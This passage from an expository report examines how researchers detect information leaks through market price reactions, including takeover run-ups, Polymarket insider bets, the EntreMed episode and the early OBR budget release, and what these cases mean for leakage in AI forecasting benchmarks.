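Hu and colleagues argue that early access made the market more efficient. They compared the Michigan index with two business surveys that had no early release, and found that futures kept drifting for several seconds after those surveys came out. When Thomson Reuters ended the arrangement in July 2013, a similar drift appeared after the Michigan index. Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary investors traded at fully adjusted prices and did not suffer, provided that they knew to stay out of the market for those two seconds. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tiered Information Disclosure*, studied individual shares and took a less favourable view, because traders who bought and sold aggressively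 during the early window made substantial profits. The two findings are compatible, because prices can be accurate by 9:55:00 even if someone lost money by trading at 9:54:58.

Automated traders now react to official announcements even faster. Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur (2018), in *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders*, found that S&P 500 futures and a large fund that tracks the index respond to economic news within five milliseconds. Competition keeps profits modest, at roughly $50,000 per announcement in the futures and $19,000 in the fund.

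Company news is harder to study because most American firms report earnings outside normal trading hours, when prices are patchy. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, developed a statistical test for price jumps in these conditions and applied it to 50 heavily traded shares from 2008 to 2020. They found a jump in more than 90% of the after-hours sessions with an earnings announcement, compared with 3.67% of those without one. They then simulated a trader who bought when earnings beat expectations and sold when they fell short. From 2008 to 2015, this trader could wait ten seconds and still make an average of 0.80% per trade. From 2016, after paying the bid-ask spread (the gap between the buying and selling prices), the trader made no reliable profit, even without a delay.

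### Every test assumes a model of normal returns

An abnormal return is only as reliable as the estimate of the normal return. Fama (1970) pointed out that no one can test whether prices "fully reflect" available information without first specifying what returns investors should expect. If a share keeps rising for months after an announcement, the market may have been slow to understand the news, or the share may be riskier than the model of normal returns assumes and investors may have earned the usual higher return for that risk. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, because each test of how well a market uses information also tests the model.

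Errors in the estimated normal return add up over time. If the model understates the normal return by 0.03 percentage points a day, the error is too small to notice beside daily noise of 2%, but after 250 trading days it has grown to 7.5 percentage points. Averaging over hundreds of firms reduces the noise but not an error they all share. This is one reason economists still disagree about slow price drifts after earnings announcements. Christensen and colleagues cite one recent paper that found these drifts had weakened considerably since the early 2000s and another that found they had not vanished.

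Even a one-day test can go wrong if the market moves sharply. Suppose a share's true b is 1.5 but the researcher estimates it as 1.2. On a day when the market rises 6%, this error alone produces an abnormal return of 1.8%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a well-known study of political connections, which measured how financial firms' shares reacted when the choice of a new US Treasury Secretary became known during the 2008 crisis. Daily returns exceeded 6% on several of the days studied. The original study found that connections were worth a great deal, but the effect disappeared when Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu compared each firm with a portfolio of other shares chosen to match its earlier returns.

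The same technique casts doubt on an apparent case of early trading. Shares about to join the S&P 500 tend to rise before the announcement, and some researchers have suspected that traders were buying in anticipation. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that this early rise vanished under their method, although the jump at the announcement remained, so the apparent anticipation may have been an error in the model. But their method also assumes that relationships between shares stay stable, and it performed only a little better when they checked it against the results of close takeover contests. They still consider the traditional method reliable over short windows when the timing of events is unrelated to market conditions.

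### Reading a price reaction

A clear abnormal return on a known date is good evidence that some traders learned or understood something that the price had not fully reflected. It does not show who they were, how they found out, or whether their information was new or correct. Douglas Aircraft's shares rose on misplaced optimism, and "Open sources that few people read" describes a price jump on old news.

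Sometimes the event date is uncertain. A newspaper report on Tuesday morning may repeat news that traders heard before the market closed on Monday. The usual remedy, according to MacKinlay, is to widen the event window to two days. For the drug company, this would raise the abnormal return needed from about 4% to 5.7%. The remedy fails for events such as new regulations, which politicians may debate for months while the price gradually adjusts as passage becomes more or less likely. MacKinlay notes that event studies have been less useful for such events, because the market didn't learn the outcome on a single day. Even exact timestamps from an automated feed can be misleading. Quartz's *More evidence that Thomson Reuters data may be leaking out earlier* describes how a clock error led Thomson Reuters to send a manufacturing index to high-speed traders 15 milliseconds early, which matters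 when prices react within five milliseconds.

Thin trading causes another delay. A share's closing price is the price of its last trade, so if nobody trades after lunch, news that arrives at three o'clock will show up in the next day's return. Correcting for this makes little difference to most studies of daily returns, but the delay matters a great deal to anyone trying to date a leak to the minute. A wide bid-ask spread can also hide information. Grégoire and Martineau (2022), whose study Christensen and colleagues discuss, found that across a broad range of American companies, the spread before an earnings announcement was usually wide enough to contain the closing price afterwards. In those cases, a trader who knew the closing price in advance could not have profited. But in Christensen and colleagues' sample of heavily traded shares, the later price lay outside the earlier spread 93%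 of the time.

Several pieces of news may also arrive together. An earnings announcement can contain sales figures, a profit forecast and a change in the dividend, and the share price reflects only their combined effect. The news may also concern another company. Christensen and colleagues found that one firm's earnings announcement makes jumps in other firms' shares more likely, especially within the same industry. If the drug maker's shares rose on 17 June, investors might have learned about the committee's vote, or a rival might have reported strong sales of a similar drug.

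A lack of reaction is even harder to interpret. Suppose again that approval would make the company's shares worth $14 and refusal $6. If investors put the chance of approval at p, and nothing else affects the price, the shares trade at $6 + $8p. At 50% they trade at $10, and approval lifts them by 40%. At 95% they trade at $13.60, so approval lifts them by only 2.9%, which is below the 4% needed to stand out. An event study may therefore detect no price movement even when everyone learns the outcome at the same moment.

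## Outcomes that leak to a few people before they are announced

Before one company announces an offer for another, it has to tell directors, lawyers, bankers, public relations advisers and the people who print the documents. The offer is usually well above the current share price, so anyone who hears about it early can profit by buying the target's shares. Takeovers are therefore a good place to look for leaks, and researchers can average over many targets, which makes a leak easier to detect than in one company's price.

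### Prices that rise before a takeover bid

Keown and Pinkerton (1981), in *Merger Announcements and Insider Trading Activity*, studied 194 American companies whose takeovers became public between 1975 and 1978. They wrote to each company to ask for the date of the first public announcement. They then estimated normal returns over 100 trading days ending about five weeks before that date, and averaged the abnormal returns of all the targets.

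| Trading day | Average abnormal return that day | Running total | Targets with a positive abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days before | +0.4% | 0.0% | 46% |
| 10 days before | +0.4% | 4.1% | 51% |
| 5 days before | +0.7% | 6.8% | 56% |
| 1 day before | +2.6% | 13.3% | 64% |
| Announcement | +12.0% | 25.3% | 84% |
| 1 day after | +1.4% | 26.7% | 53% |

About half of the total rise in share prices came before the mergers were announced. Average trading volume in the final week before the announcement was 247% higher than three months earlier. Keown and Pinkerton concluded that merger plans were badly kept secrets and that trading on them was widespread.

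Company insiders who must report their trades to the SEC don't seem to have been responsible. At 148 of the 194 targets, they made no open-market trades in the month before the announcement. Keown and Pinkerton took this as a sign that insiders were trading through other people, but the records would look the same if the buyers were outsiders who had guessed that a bid was coming.

Jarrell and Poulsen (1989) examined that second possibility using 172 successful cash tender offers made between 1981 and 1985. In a tender offer, a bidder offers to buy shares directly from the shareholders. They concluded that investors could often use legitimate sources to anticipate a bid, such as press speculation about likely targets and the disclosure that American law requires from an investor who acquires more than 5% of a company. But press speculation is not always a legitimate source, because a reporter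 may have heard about the bid from an insider or may have written the story because the price was already rising.

Both samples also contain only takeovers that happened. Suppose newspapers name ten companies as likely targets, investors bid up the shares of all ten, and four of them receive offers. A study of those four would find that the share price rose before every offer, just as it might if somebody had leaked the plans. The data would not include the six companies that received no offer, whose price rises would show that investors were guessing.

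Meulbroek (1992), in *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading*, used SEC records of illegal trading to identify the days when insiders had bought. The average abnormal return on those days was 3%. Insiders traded on only a few of the days before each takeover announcement, yet almost half of the run-up happened on those days. This is much better evidence that leaks move prices. It does not show that leaks cause half of the run-up in takeovers generally, because the SEC had caught these insiders, and an unusual price rise may be one reason it investigated them.

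The same doubt applies to earnings announcements. MacKinlay found that prices drifted up before good news and down before bad news, and took this to mean that investors were gradually learning what would be announced. Some may have had the figures early. Others could have worked them out from a competitor's results or from sales data that appeared after the analysts had made their forecasts.

### Well-timed bets

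The prediction market Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain under wallet addresses, so anyone can follow an account's bets without knowing who owns it. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, describe six new wallets that bet on an American strike on Iran by 28 February 2026. These wallets bought some contracts for as little as 10 cents in the hours before the attack and made about $1.2 million in total. One account placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and made about $553,000.

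Mitts and Ofir then looked for similar patterns in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of a wallet with a market on five features:

- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
- its size compared with the same trader's other bets
- its profit
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader bet on one side

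Mitts and Ofir scored each pairing of a trader and an event, because a trader may have inside knowledge of one event and none about the next. They flagged 210,718 pairs as suspicious, and the traders in those pairs won 69.9% of the time. That rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the average in a permutation test, which reshuffles the data to estimate what chance would produce. They estimated the anomalous profit at about $143 million.

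The win rate is weaker evidence than it first appears because profit is one of the five features, so the screen favours bets that won. Someone who bought only contracts priced at 70 cents should also win about 70% of the time without inside information.

Mitts and Ofir regard $143 million as almost certainly too low, because they counted only purchases, left out positions below $500 and could not detect people who kept their bets small to avoid notice. But the figure could be too high as a measure of profit from leaks. They acknowledge that some flagged bets may be coincidences, or one half of a strategy that lost money elsewhere. Some of the traders had also done better research. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts said that some people had built county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential election. He would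 call their results nonpublic information, because the rest of the world did not have them. But people who bet on the basis of such a model are not using a leaked result, because the election has not happened yet.

Criminal investigators can sometimes find out what a trader knew. In the clearest American case, federal prosecutors indicted Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, on 23 April 2026. He allegedly made about $409,881 from thirteen Polymarket trades by using classified information about the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes this as the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. The CFTC also brought a case. Mitts said that the trader had used a personal email address and was unusually easy to trace.

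Federal prosecutors in New York have also indicted a Google engineer, who allegedly used confidential data on search traffic to bet on the company's annual ranking of popular searches. The engineer allegedly made more than $1 million in profit under the name "AlphaRaccoon". Israeli prosecutors indicted a civilian and a military reservist on 12 February 2026. Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, reports that the charges concern bets on Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, and that one account placed seven bets on questions such as whether Israel would attack on a particular Friday. All three cases rest on evidence about what the traders had access to, which an unusual bet alone cannot provide.

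### Inside knowledge or hard work

Before the 2026 Super Bowl, a 21-year-old flew from Cincinnati to San Francisco, stood outside the stadium and timed rehearsals of the national anthem with a stopwatch. He reportedly made more than $50,000 by betting on how long the anthem would last. Three law professors, Haugh, Holden and Turk, tell the story in *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). They think prediction markets should reward this kind of research, because he stole nothing and broke no confidence. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (2026), Macey and Enriques also want traders who obtain information lawfully to remain free to trade.

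Someone looking only at the price would have trouble telling his bets from those of a singer's assistant who had seen the schedule, because both would buy heavily on one side shortly before the event and probably win. Traders' histories help a little. Nechepurenko describes a study by Gomez-Cram and colleagues (2026), who took accounts that had bet on at least ten events and replayed each account's history 10,000 times. They kept the events, sizes and times of the bets but chose at random whether the account bought or sold. About 3% of accounts did so much better than their random versions that luck was an unlikely explanation. When the researchers repeated the test on events they had held back, 44% of the accounts they had classed as skilled were classed as skilled again.

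This is good evidence that some traders keep beating the market, but it doesn't show how. Someone who understands basketball well could get the same result as someone who regularly receives secret briefings. The test also excludes someone who opens an account, makes one bet on a military strike and never bets again. Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule for such accounts, based on features such as recent creation and a focus on a single event, and flagged 1,950 suspected insiders. Nobody has established how many of them had inside information.

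A pattern across several events can make a leak more plausible. In *Trading on Violence*, Sethi refers to compelling evidence of insider trading before the earnings announcements of a group of companies that share an auditor. An outsider could be good at predicting one company's earnings, but it is harder to see why the companies they predict well would all share an auditor.

### A score for leakage

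Some researchers study the price and ignore the traders. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes an Information Leakage Score, which measures how much of a market's total movement happened before the news:

Score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

The final price is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Suppose a market on the heart drug opens at 0.30 and has reached 0.60 just before the regulator announces its approval. The price moves 0.70 in total, 0.30 of it before the announcement, so the score is 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The score is 0 if the price just before the news is the same as the opening price, 1 if it has already reached the final price, and negative if it has moved away from the final price.

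The score can be misleading when a market is nearly certain from the start. In December 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether the US politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be named in newly released files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The market opened at 0.94 and rose to 0.996 before the time Nechepurenko used for the news, and the answer was "yes". The score is 0.056/0.060, or about 0.93, although traders had learned very little. Someone who copied the market price would have improved their Brier score by less than 0.004 by waiting, compared with an improvement from 0.49 to 0.16 in the heart-drug market.

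Nechepurenko therefore restricts the score to markets whose opening price is between 0.10 and 0.90 and whose total movement is at least 0.05. The movement requirement is redundant, since a market that opens in that range must move by at least 0.10 to reach 0 or 1. A specific event must also settle the question, and the score must not change much when the researcher uses a slightly different time for the news.

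A more basic problem is that the score can be well above zero without a leak, even when a market meets all these conditions. The heart-drug price might have risen from 0.30 to 0.60 because the regulator's outside advisers voted for approval at an open meeting, and the score would still be 0.43. Nechepurenko's suggestion that the score should be close to zero in an efficient market without private information holds only if no useful public information arrives before the final news.

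Suppose a market opens at 0.50, an honest public report then moves it to 0.80 or 0.20 with equal probability, and both new prices are accurate. Of the markets that end in "yes", four-fifths move to 0.80 and score 0.6, and one-fifth move to 0.20 and score −0.6. Their average score is 0.36, and by symmetry so is the average for markets that end in "no". Looking back from known outcomes therefore makes ordinary anticipation look like advance knowledge, as it does in the takeover samples.

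Nechepurenko's pilot study failed for a different reason. It compared 725 markets on military, corporate and regulatory events, where leaks seemed plausible, with 683 control markets, mostly on sports results and counts of things such as posts. The controls had positive scores more often than the others. For most markets, Nechepurenko could not recover the time of the news and instead used a point 24 hours before resolution. That point usually falls before the result of a football match, which ends shortly before its market resolves, but often falls after the news of a court verdict or a regulator's decision, which may be public for days before resolution.

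This mistiming makes the comparison unreliable, but it doesn't fully explain the result. A price recorded after the news should already be close to the outcome, which would raise the suspected markets' scores. Nechepurenko also tried points six hours, two hours and one hour before resolution. The share of positive scores fell as the point moved closer to resolution and reached zero at two hours, which one would not expect if the score were detecting leaks.

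Nechepurenko looked for the correct release time in only one case, and concluded that the score still did not show informed trading. The case was another market, on whether the Epstein files would name Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister. It opened at 0.17 and scored 0.55 with the 24-hour rule. News reports showed that the relevant photographs had come out more than four days before the time the rule had given, and with the correct time the score was 0.57. But eight of the fifteen wallets that had seemed to bet early had started after the photographs were public. One wallet accounted for 92.6% of the remaining early bets on "yes", and it had traded in more than 5,000 markets since 2022, whereas insiders are usually pictured using new accounts. The price had also crashed and recovered after the release, probably because traders disagreed about whether a photograph counted as a file.

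### Questions with a deadline

The most suspicious bets tend to be on questions such as "Will the US strike Iran by 28 February?" These suit an insider who knows when something will happen, but they complicate the score because the price should fall as the deadline approaches and the event hasn't happened. Suppose a market opens at 40% thirty days before its deadline, and the daily chance of a strike stays the same until one happens. With ten days left and no strike, the price should be about 16%. If a strike then comes as a complete surprise, the score is (0.16 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or −0.4, even though nobody had misleading information.

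Nechepurenko's version of the score for deadline questions uses the price just before the event becomes public. A later refinement subtracts the price that the passage of time alone would have produced. If insiders had pushed the price to 30% before the strike, the uncorrected score would still be negative, at −0.17. The corrected score would be (0.30 − 0.16)/0.60, or about 0.23, which at least has the right sign.

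The deadline version is hard to apply to real cases. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) covers eighteen markets on the US-Iran conflict and completes the calculation for one, the only market that met every requirement. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) started with 12,708 markets and could compute a score for 88. Only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable when the time of the event moved slightly.

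Of 32 markets linked to documented suspicions of insider trading, only one qualified. That market was on whether the SEC would approve a Bitcoin fund, and it scored 0.012. Fourteen of the others were excluded because their wording was too vague to give the event a single time. For instance, it was unclear what counted as a "strike" or as being in "custody". When Nechepurenko dated a sample of events a second time, the two dates matched to the day in only 57.8% of cases. A benchmark's organisers could use such a score to choose markets for closer inspection, but not to certify that an outcome had stayed secret.

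### When a model follows the insiders

An AI system can benefit from a leak indirectly, through market prices. Suppose the heart-drug market stands at 70% on 11 June, and someone who has heard about the committee's vote then bets enough to push it to 90% by the next day. A model that copies the price would improve its score from 0.09 on the first day to 0.01 on the second without reasoning any better.

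The model could find the price on the market's page or in a news story about a sudden rush of bets. If the bets are on a public blockchain, it could also look them up. ACDC's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) warns that if speculators can spot insider bets and act on them immediately, military and intelligence agencies can do the same. An AI agent with the right tools could too. Blocking prediction-market sites, as Wang and colleagues did, does not block news articles that quote the odds.

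There is a good case for treating such a forecast as legitimate. The reason for the price movement is secret, but the price is public, and a live forecaster is supposed to use public evidence. Someone who needs to know whether the drug will be approved would rather have an accurate forecast than one that ignores the best clue. Telling an informative price movement from a meaningless one is also a useful skill, because prices jump on false rumours, large bettors make mistakes, and some people may trade to mislead others.

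The opposing view is that the score then measures access to other people's information. Two models with equal judgement would get different scores if only one could see the market, or if one answered a day later. The advantage would also disappear on questions that no insider had bet on, including many that governments and firms most want answered. A high average score on a benchmark full of well-informed markets could therefore poorly predict how the model would do elsewhere.

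The right view depends on what the researchers claim. If they claim that a complete system gives useful forecasts in practice, the system should be free to read market prices. If they claim that one model reasons better than another, both models should forecast at the same moment, with either the same access to prices or none. Researchers can also compare each forecast with the market price at that moment, as discussed in "Live forecasting benchmarks and answers that already exist".

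Under the definitions used here, a price moved by insiders is usually partial leakage, not contamination, because a live forecaster who sees 90% still does not have the outcome. The distinction is harder to draw as the price approaches 100%. It is clearer when the answer itself gets out early, as with the British budget document in "Open sources that few people read". In a retrospective test dated 12 June, the 90% price is also admissible, as long as the researchers use a snapshot from that day.

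Organisers can also consider how many people are likely to know the answer early. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that informed trading moved prices more in markets tied to a single name, such as one company, than in broad ones. A question about one firm's product launch therefore carries more risk of a leak than a question about the whole economy, although a few officials may also see an economic figure early. Organisers could report results for risky questions separately, with the market price at each forecast date, so readers can see how much of a model's success depends on those questions. Dropping them all would remove much of what forecasters are useful for.

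## Open sources that few people read

On Friday 1 May 1998, shares in EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company, closed at $12.06. That Sunday *The New York Times* ran a front-page story about two of the company's experimental drugs, which had made large tumours in mice disappear. The shares opened at $85 on Monday and closed at $51.81, more than four times Friday's price.

*Nature* had published the main results five months earlier, on 27 November 1997, and several newspapers, including the *New York Times* itself, had reported them then. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, the shares rose 28% to $15.25 on 28 November. They had lost nearly all of that gain by May. EntreMed's chief financial officer attributed the second, much larger jump to the article making more people aware of the research, not to any new finding.

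*Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001) made the case famous among economists. The share price stayed above $30 for the three weeks after the Monday, though it should soon have fallen back if investors had simply got carried away that day. In November 1998 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that other laboratories had failed to reproduce the results. The shares fell 24% that day but still closed at about twice their price before the front-page story.

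An event study would give the wrong date for this news with high statistical confidence. Even if EntreMed's shares typically moved by 5% a day for unrelated reasons, a rise of 330% is 66 standard errors. Suppose a forecasting platform had asked in January 1998 whether researchers would report such results by June. An organiser who relied on the share price would conclude that nobody could have known the answer before May, although any model that had read *Nature* already had it. The jump shows only that many traders began to act on something that Monday. Some had just heard of the drugs, and others may have known about them for months and bought because they expected others to buy.

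The Sunday story added a quotation in which the Nobel laureate James Watson predicted a cure for cancer within two years. He later disputed the quotation. But an eminent scientist's enthusiasm is a weak reason for a company's value to quadruple.

### Old news and unread filings

EntreMed is an extreme case, but investors react to old news quite often. In *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, Tetlock (2011) measured how stale a news story was by comparing its words with those of the previous ten stories about the same company. Share prices moved less on stale stories than on fresh ones, but they still moved, and part of the movement reversed over the following week. The reversals were larger in shares that individual investors traded heavily, which suggests that these investors mistook old information for new.

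Fedyk and Hodson (2023), in *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, found that finance professionals also had difficulty recognising old information when an article combined it from several earlier sources. On the Bloomberg terminal, a news and data service for traders, such articles moved prices more than reprints did, and the movements later reversed. A researcher who sees a price jump can therefore look for a reversal as a sign of stale news, though this check would have missed the EntreMed case.

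The opposite error is to conclude that information was not public just because the price did not move. American companies must file annual reports with the SEC, which posts them online, where anyone can read them. Loughran and McDonald removed automated traffic from the SEC's server logs and found that investors requested the average company's annual report only 28.4 times right after its release (*The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, 2017).

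In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen tested whether these neglected reports contained anything useful by comparing the wording of each company's reports with that of its earlier ones, using filings from 1995 to 2014. Companies usually copy most of the text from one year to the next, so a large change often means that something has happened, usually something bad. Prices hardly reacted when the reports came out, but an investor who bought the companies whose reports had changed little and bet against those whose reports had changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard risk models predict, depending on the version of the strategy. The joint-hypothesis problem applies here too, since those models could be wrong. However, the changes also predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies, which are hard to explain as an error in those models.

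Markets take longer to absorb news that is less prominent. *Front-Page News* (Fedyk, 2024) compared articles of similar importance whose prominence on the Bloomberg terminal differed for reasons unrelated to their content. Prices absorbed the prominent articles within an hour but took more than two days to absorb the others. A language model can compare two annual reports in seconds, so it can find information well before enough investors have noticed it to move the price.

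### Public, whether or not anyone looks

In *Faberge*, the SEC asked whether a company had used recognised channels and given investors time to react. British criminal law on insider dealing is more favourable to people who search for obscure information. Section 58 of the Criminal Justice Act 1993 treats information as "made public" if it is in records that a statute opens to public inspection, or if people likely to deal in the shares can readily acquire it. Anything derived from public information is also public. A court may also treat information as public even if only people with diligence or expertise could acquire it, readers had to pay a fee, or it was published only outside the United Kingdom.

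Some American decisions might have gone the other way under these rules. The Second Circuit refused to treat a Canadian trade paper and a minister's statement in Ontario as disclosure of Texas Gulf's strike, but under section 58 a foreign publication can be enough. The SEC rejected the AutEx wire service because it had too few subscribers, but under section 58 information can be public even if it reaches only a section of the public. In the heart drug example, if a statute opens the regulator's register to public inspection, the approval becomes public at 9 p.m. on 17 June, even though no one has read the entry yet.

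Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices market abuse, describes in its handbook a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and calls a broker to sell shares in the factory's owner. The passenger has used public information, because anyone on the train could have seen the fire.

Australian judges took this reasoning further in *R v Firns* (2001). Firns bought shares in Carpenter Pacific Resources, a mining company, after Papua New Guinea's Supreme Court overturned regulations that threatened the company's exploration rights. The court gave its ruling in open court, but investors in Australia had not yet heard about it. Australian law treats information as generally available if it consists of "readily observable matter". The trial judge directed the jury to consider whether the ruling was readily observable in Australia, and the jury convicted Firns.

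The New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal acquitted Firns by two votes to one. According to AICD's *The inside track is getting even faster*, the majority held that it did not matter how many people had observed the information. Australian law requires that announcements aimed at investors, such as press releases, have a reasonable time to spread before insiders such as directors may trade on them. Readily observable matter needs no such delay, so a person who hears the information in court may trade on it at once.

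For an AI test, the Australian and British rules are closer to reachability than the American one, but they still differ from it because what a model can reach depends on its tools. A model with no tools cannot observe a courtroom in Port Moresby, but one with a subscription to a legal database might find the judgment before any journalist does.

### Analysts who work from public records

American courts have disagreed over whether an analyst can reveal anything new by studying public documents. The question arises when shareholders sue a company for fraud. They must show that they lost money because an event, called a "corrective disclosure", revealed the truth to the market. They usually also rely on a presumption that prices reflect all public information. If an analyst found the fraud in public records, that presumption weakens the shareholders' case, because it implies that the price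 already reflected those records.

In *Meyer v. Greene* (2013), shareholders of the Florida property developer St. Joe pointed to a presentation by David Einhorn, a hedge fund manager, who argued that the company had overvalued its land. St. Joe's shares fell by about 20% in two days. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, held that the presentation disclosed nothing because Einhorn had drawn on public sources, and it declined to infer from the sharp fall that the information was new. EntreMed supports that caution, but it also undermines the court's presumption that the market had already absorbed public information, since the market had not absorbed everything in *Nature*.

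The Fifth Circuit was more sympathetic to shareholders a year later in a case against Amedisys, which provides nursing care in patients' homes. *The Wall Street Journal* and a Yale professor had analyzed government payment records and found that the number of visits per patient clustered just above the level that earned the company an extra payment. The records were available to outsiders, but the judges thought it plausible that investors could not easily interpret complex data that required expert analysis. They allowed the lawsuit to continue without deciding whether the *Journal*'s article had revealed a fraud.

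In *In re BofI Holding* (2020), anonymous bloggers had used public records to attack an internet bank while betting that its shares would fall. The Ninth Circuit rejected any fixed rule on whether research in public records gives the market new information. It accepted that laborious research can do so, but did not believe that these posts had, because investors had good reason to distrust unnamed writers who stood to profit and who disclaimed the accuracy of their posts. In a related case, *Grigsby v. BofI Holding* (2020), the same court held that information was not already public merely because someone could have obtained it through a freedom of information request.

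This rule conflicts with section 58 partly because the two serve different purposes. Insider dealing law should not punish analysts for working hard, so it makes sense to treat their findings as public. In a fraud case, judges want to know when the market stopped believing something false, which may not happen until somebody does the analysis. Neither rule determines what a forecasting test should count as a leak.

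As in the heart drug case, it matters for such a test whether the model found evidence or the answer itself. A model that spots a suspicious pattern in payment records before prosecutors charge a nursing company has forecast well, but one that finds the charges in a court's online register has only read the result, even if no journalist has looked there. The section "Live benchmarks of coding, mathematics and research ability" covers the same difficulty with forgotten papers that solve supposedly new mathematics problems.

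### A budget behind a guessable address

Some files are online before anyone has announced them. The best-documented case is the *Economic and Fiscal Outlook* from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes independent forecasts of Britain's economy and public finances. The OBR planned to release the 203-page document on 26 November 2025, when the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, finished her Budget speech. It described the tax and spending measures she would announce in the speech.

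The file's address was easy to guess. The previous edition's file name ended in "March_2025", and the new one differed only in the month. According to The Stack's (2025) report on the OBR's investigation, staff knew this but assumed their website software would keep the file locked until publication. But a plug-in created a direct link that needed no password, and nobody had set up the server to block it.

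Somebody was trying to open the file before it was available. *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports 534 failed requests for its web address, starting the previous afternoon. Of these, 520 came from four internet addresses with the same service provider and carried the same unusual browser label. They arrived every 60 to 90 seconds, apart from two long pauses, so the NCSC thought it highly likely that a program was making them.

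| Time (GMT) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 November, 15.22 | Somebody first requests the address |
| 26 November, 11.02 | The OBR emails the document to its web developer |
| 11.30 to 11.35 | The developer uploads it to what staff believe is a private area |
| 11.35:17 | One of the four addresses completes the first download |
| 11.41 | Reuters reports that the Budget will raise taxes by £26.1 billion by 2029–30 |
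| 11.43 | A journalist from another outlet alerts the OBR |
| 12.07 | The developer renames the file, and a copy appears on the Internet Archive |
| 12.15 | The OBR confirms the mistake |
| 12.34 | Reeves begins her speech |
| 13.38 | Reeves finishes, the moment planned for publication |

BBC journalists also guessed the address after seeing the Reuters headlines, and they had reported almost the whole Budget before Reeves stood up to speak (BBC, 2025). Attempts to take the document down had limited effect. Cloudflare, a company that stores copies of web pages around the world to speed up access, kept supplying the file to some readers until 16.16.

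Bond traders reacted within minutes. Jackson (2025), in *Gilts swing as Budget reveals more fiscal headroom but growth downgrades*, reports that the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.500% to 4.419%. (A bond's yield falls when its price rises.) The government had £21.7 billion of room under its borrowing rule, more than the roughly £15 billion markets had expected. The yield then climbed to 4.562% as investors took in the weaker growth forecasts, before settling at 4.473%. When ING published *Gilt yields fall after autumn budget despite lack of 2026 tax hikes*, yields were 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points below their level before the leak. A researcher with only the day's opening and closing yields would have seen a small move and missed both swings.

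The OBR investigated quickly and published its first report on 1 December. It counted 43 successful requests from 32 internet addresses before the file was renamed, according to MNI's *OBR report into early EFO release* (2025). The investigators did not yet have the logs for the stored copies, which belonged to an outside supplier. With those logs, the NCSC later counted at least 24,701 downloads. Of these, 22,347 were complete and took place before the speech ended. About 984 of the complete downloads probably came from automated services, such as programs that create link previews in messaging apps.

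The OBR had also found an earlier leak, in which one person opened its March 2025 outlook early, with no sign that anybody acted on it. In the new logs, the NCSC found 16 successful requests for that outlook, all before the Chancellor had finished her speech that day. Three came from WhatsApp as it generated previews, so somebody had probably shared the link. No headline or known price movement revealed this early access, and neither an event study nor a search of news archives would have found it.

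Under the reasoning in *Firns*, the November outlook may have become public at 11.35, if a file at a guessable address is "readily observable". A British court might reach the same result under section 58, because a reader needed only diligence, although it could object that nobody can "readily acquire" a document without knowing it is there. Under *Faberge*, the earliest plausible time is the Reuters alert at 11.41, plus however long investors needed to react. By then the server had recorded only 13 downloads, including two previews.

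The FCA never had to choose. It told Parliament in a letter on 3 December that it had not begun an enforcement investigation (FCA, 2025). In July 2026 it reported that it had found no basis for further action on market abuse, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from FCA on information handling, dated 6 July 2026* (2026). Under the FCA's guidance for public bodies, updated after the leak, information can be made public on a website if the publication is "accessible". The FCA also recommends leaving up anything published by accident, to avoid a disorderly market. Removing the outlook could not help people who had missed it, and thousands of others already had copies.

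For a forecasting test, the relevant time is 11.35. If a question had asked whether the OBR would put the government's margin above £20 billion, and forecasts had stayed open until the speech ended, an agent that could open any web address might have read the answer six minutes before Reuters reported it. An agent limited to a search engine would probably have had to wait for the headlines, because the OBR's site did not list the file. The test's organisers could not have relied on the OBR to tell them who had read the file, since its first count was too low by a factor of more than 500. They would have needed a complete log of the pages their own agent opened.

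### Programs that check for unannounced files

For years, investors have used programs that scan corporate websites. Twitter planned to announce its quarterly results after the New York market closed at 4 p.m. on 28 April 2015. At 3.07 p.m. that day, Selerity, a financial data company that uses such a program, posted the figures on Twitter. Revenue was $436 million, well below what analysts had expected, and the shares closed 18% lower. Selerity said it had found the results on Twitter's investor relations site and that there had been no leak or hack.

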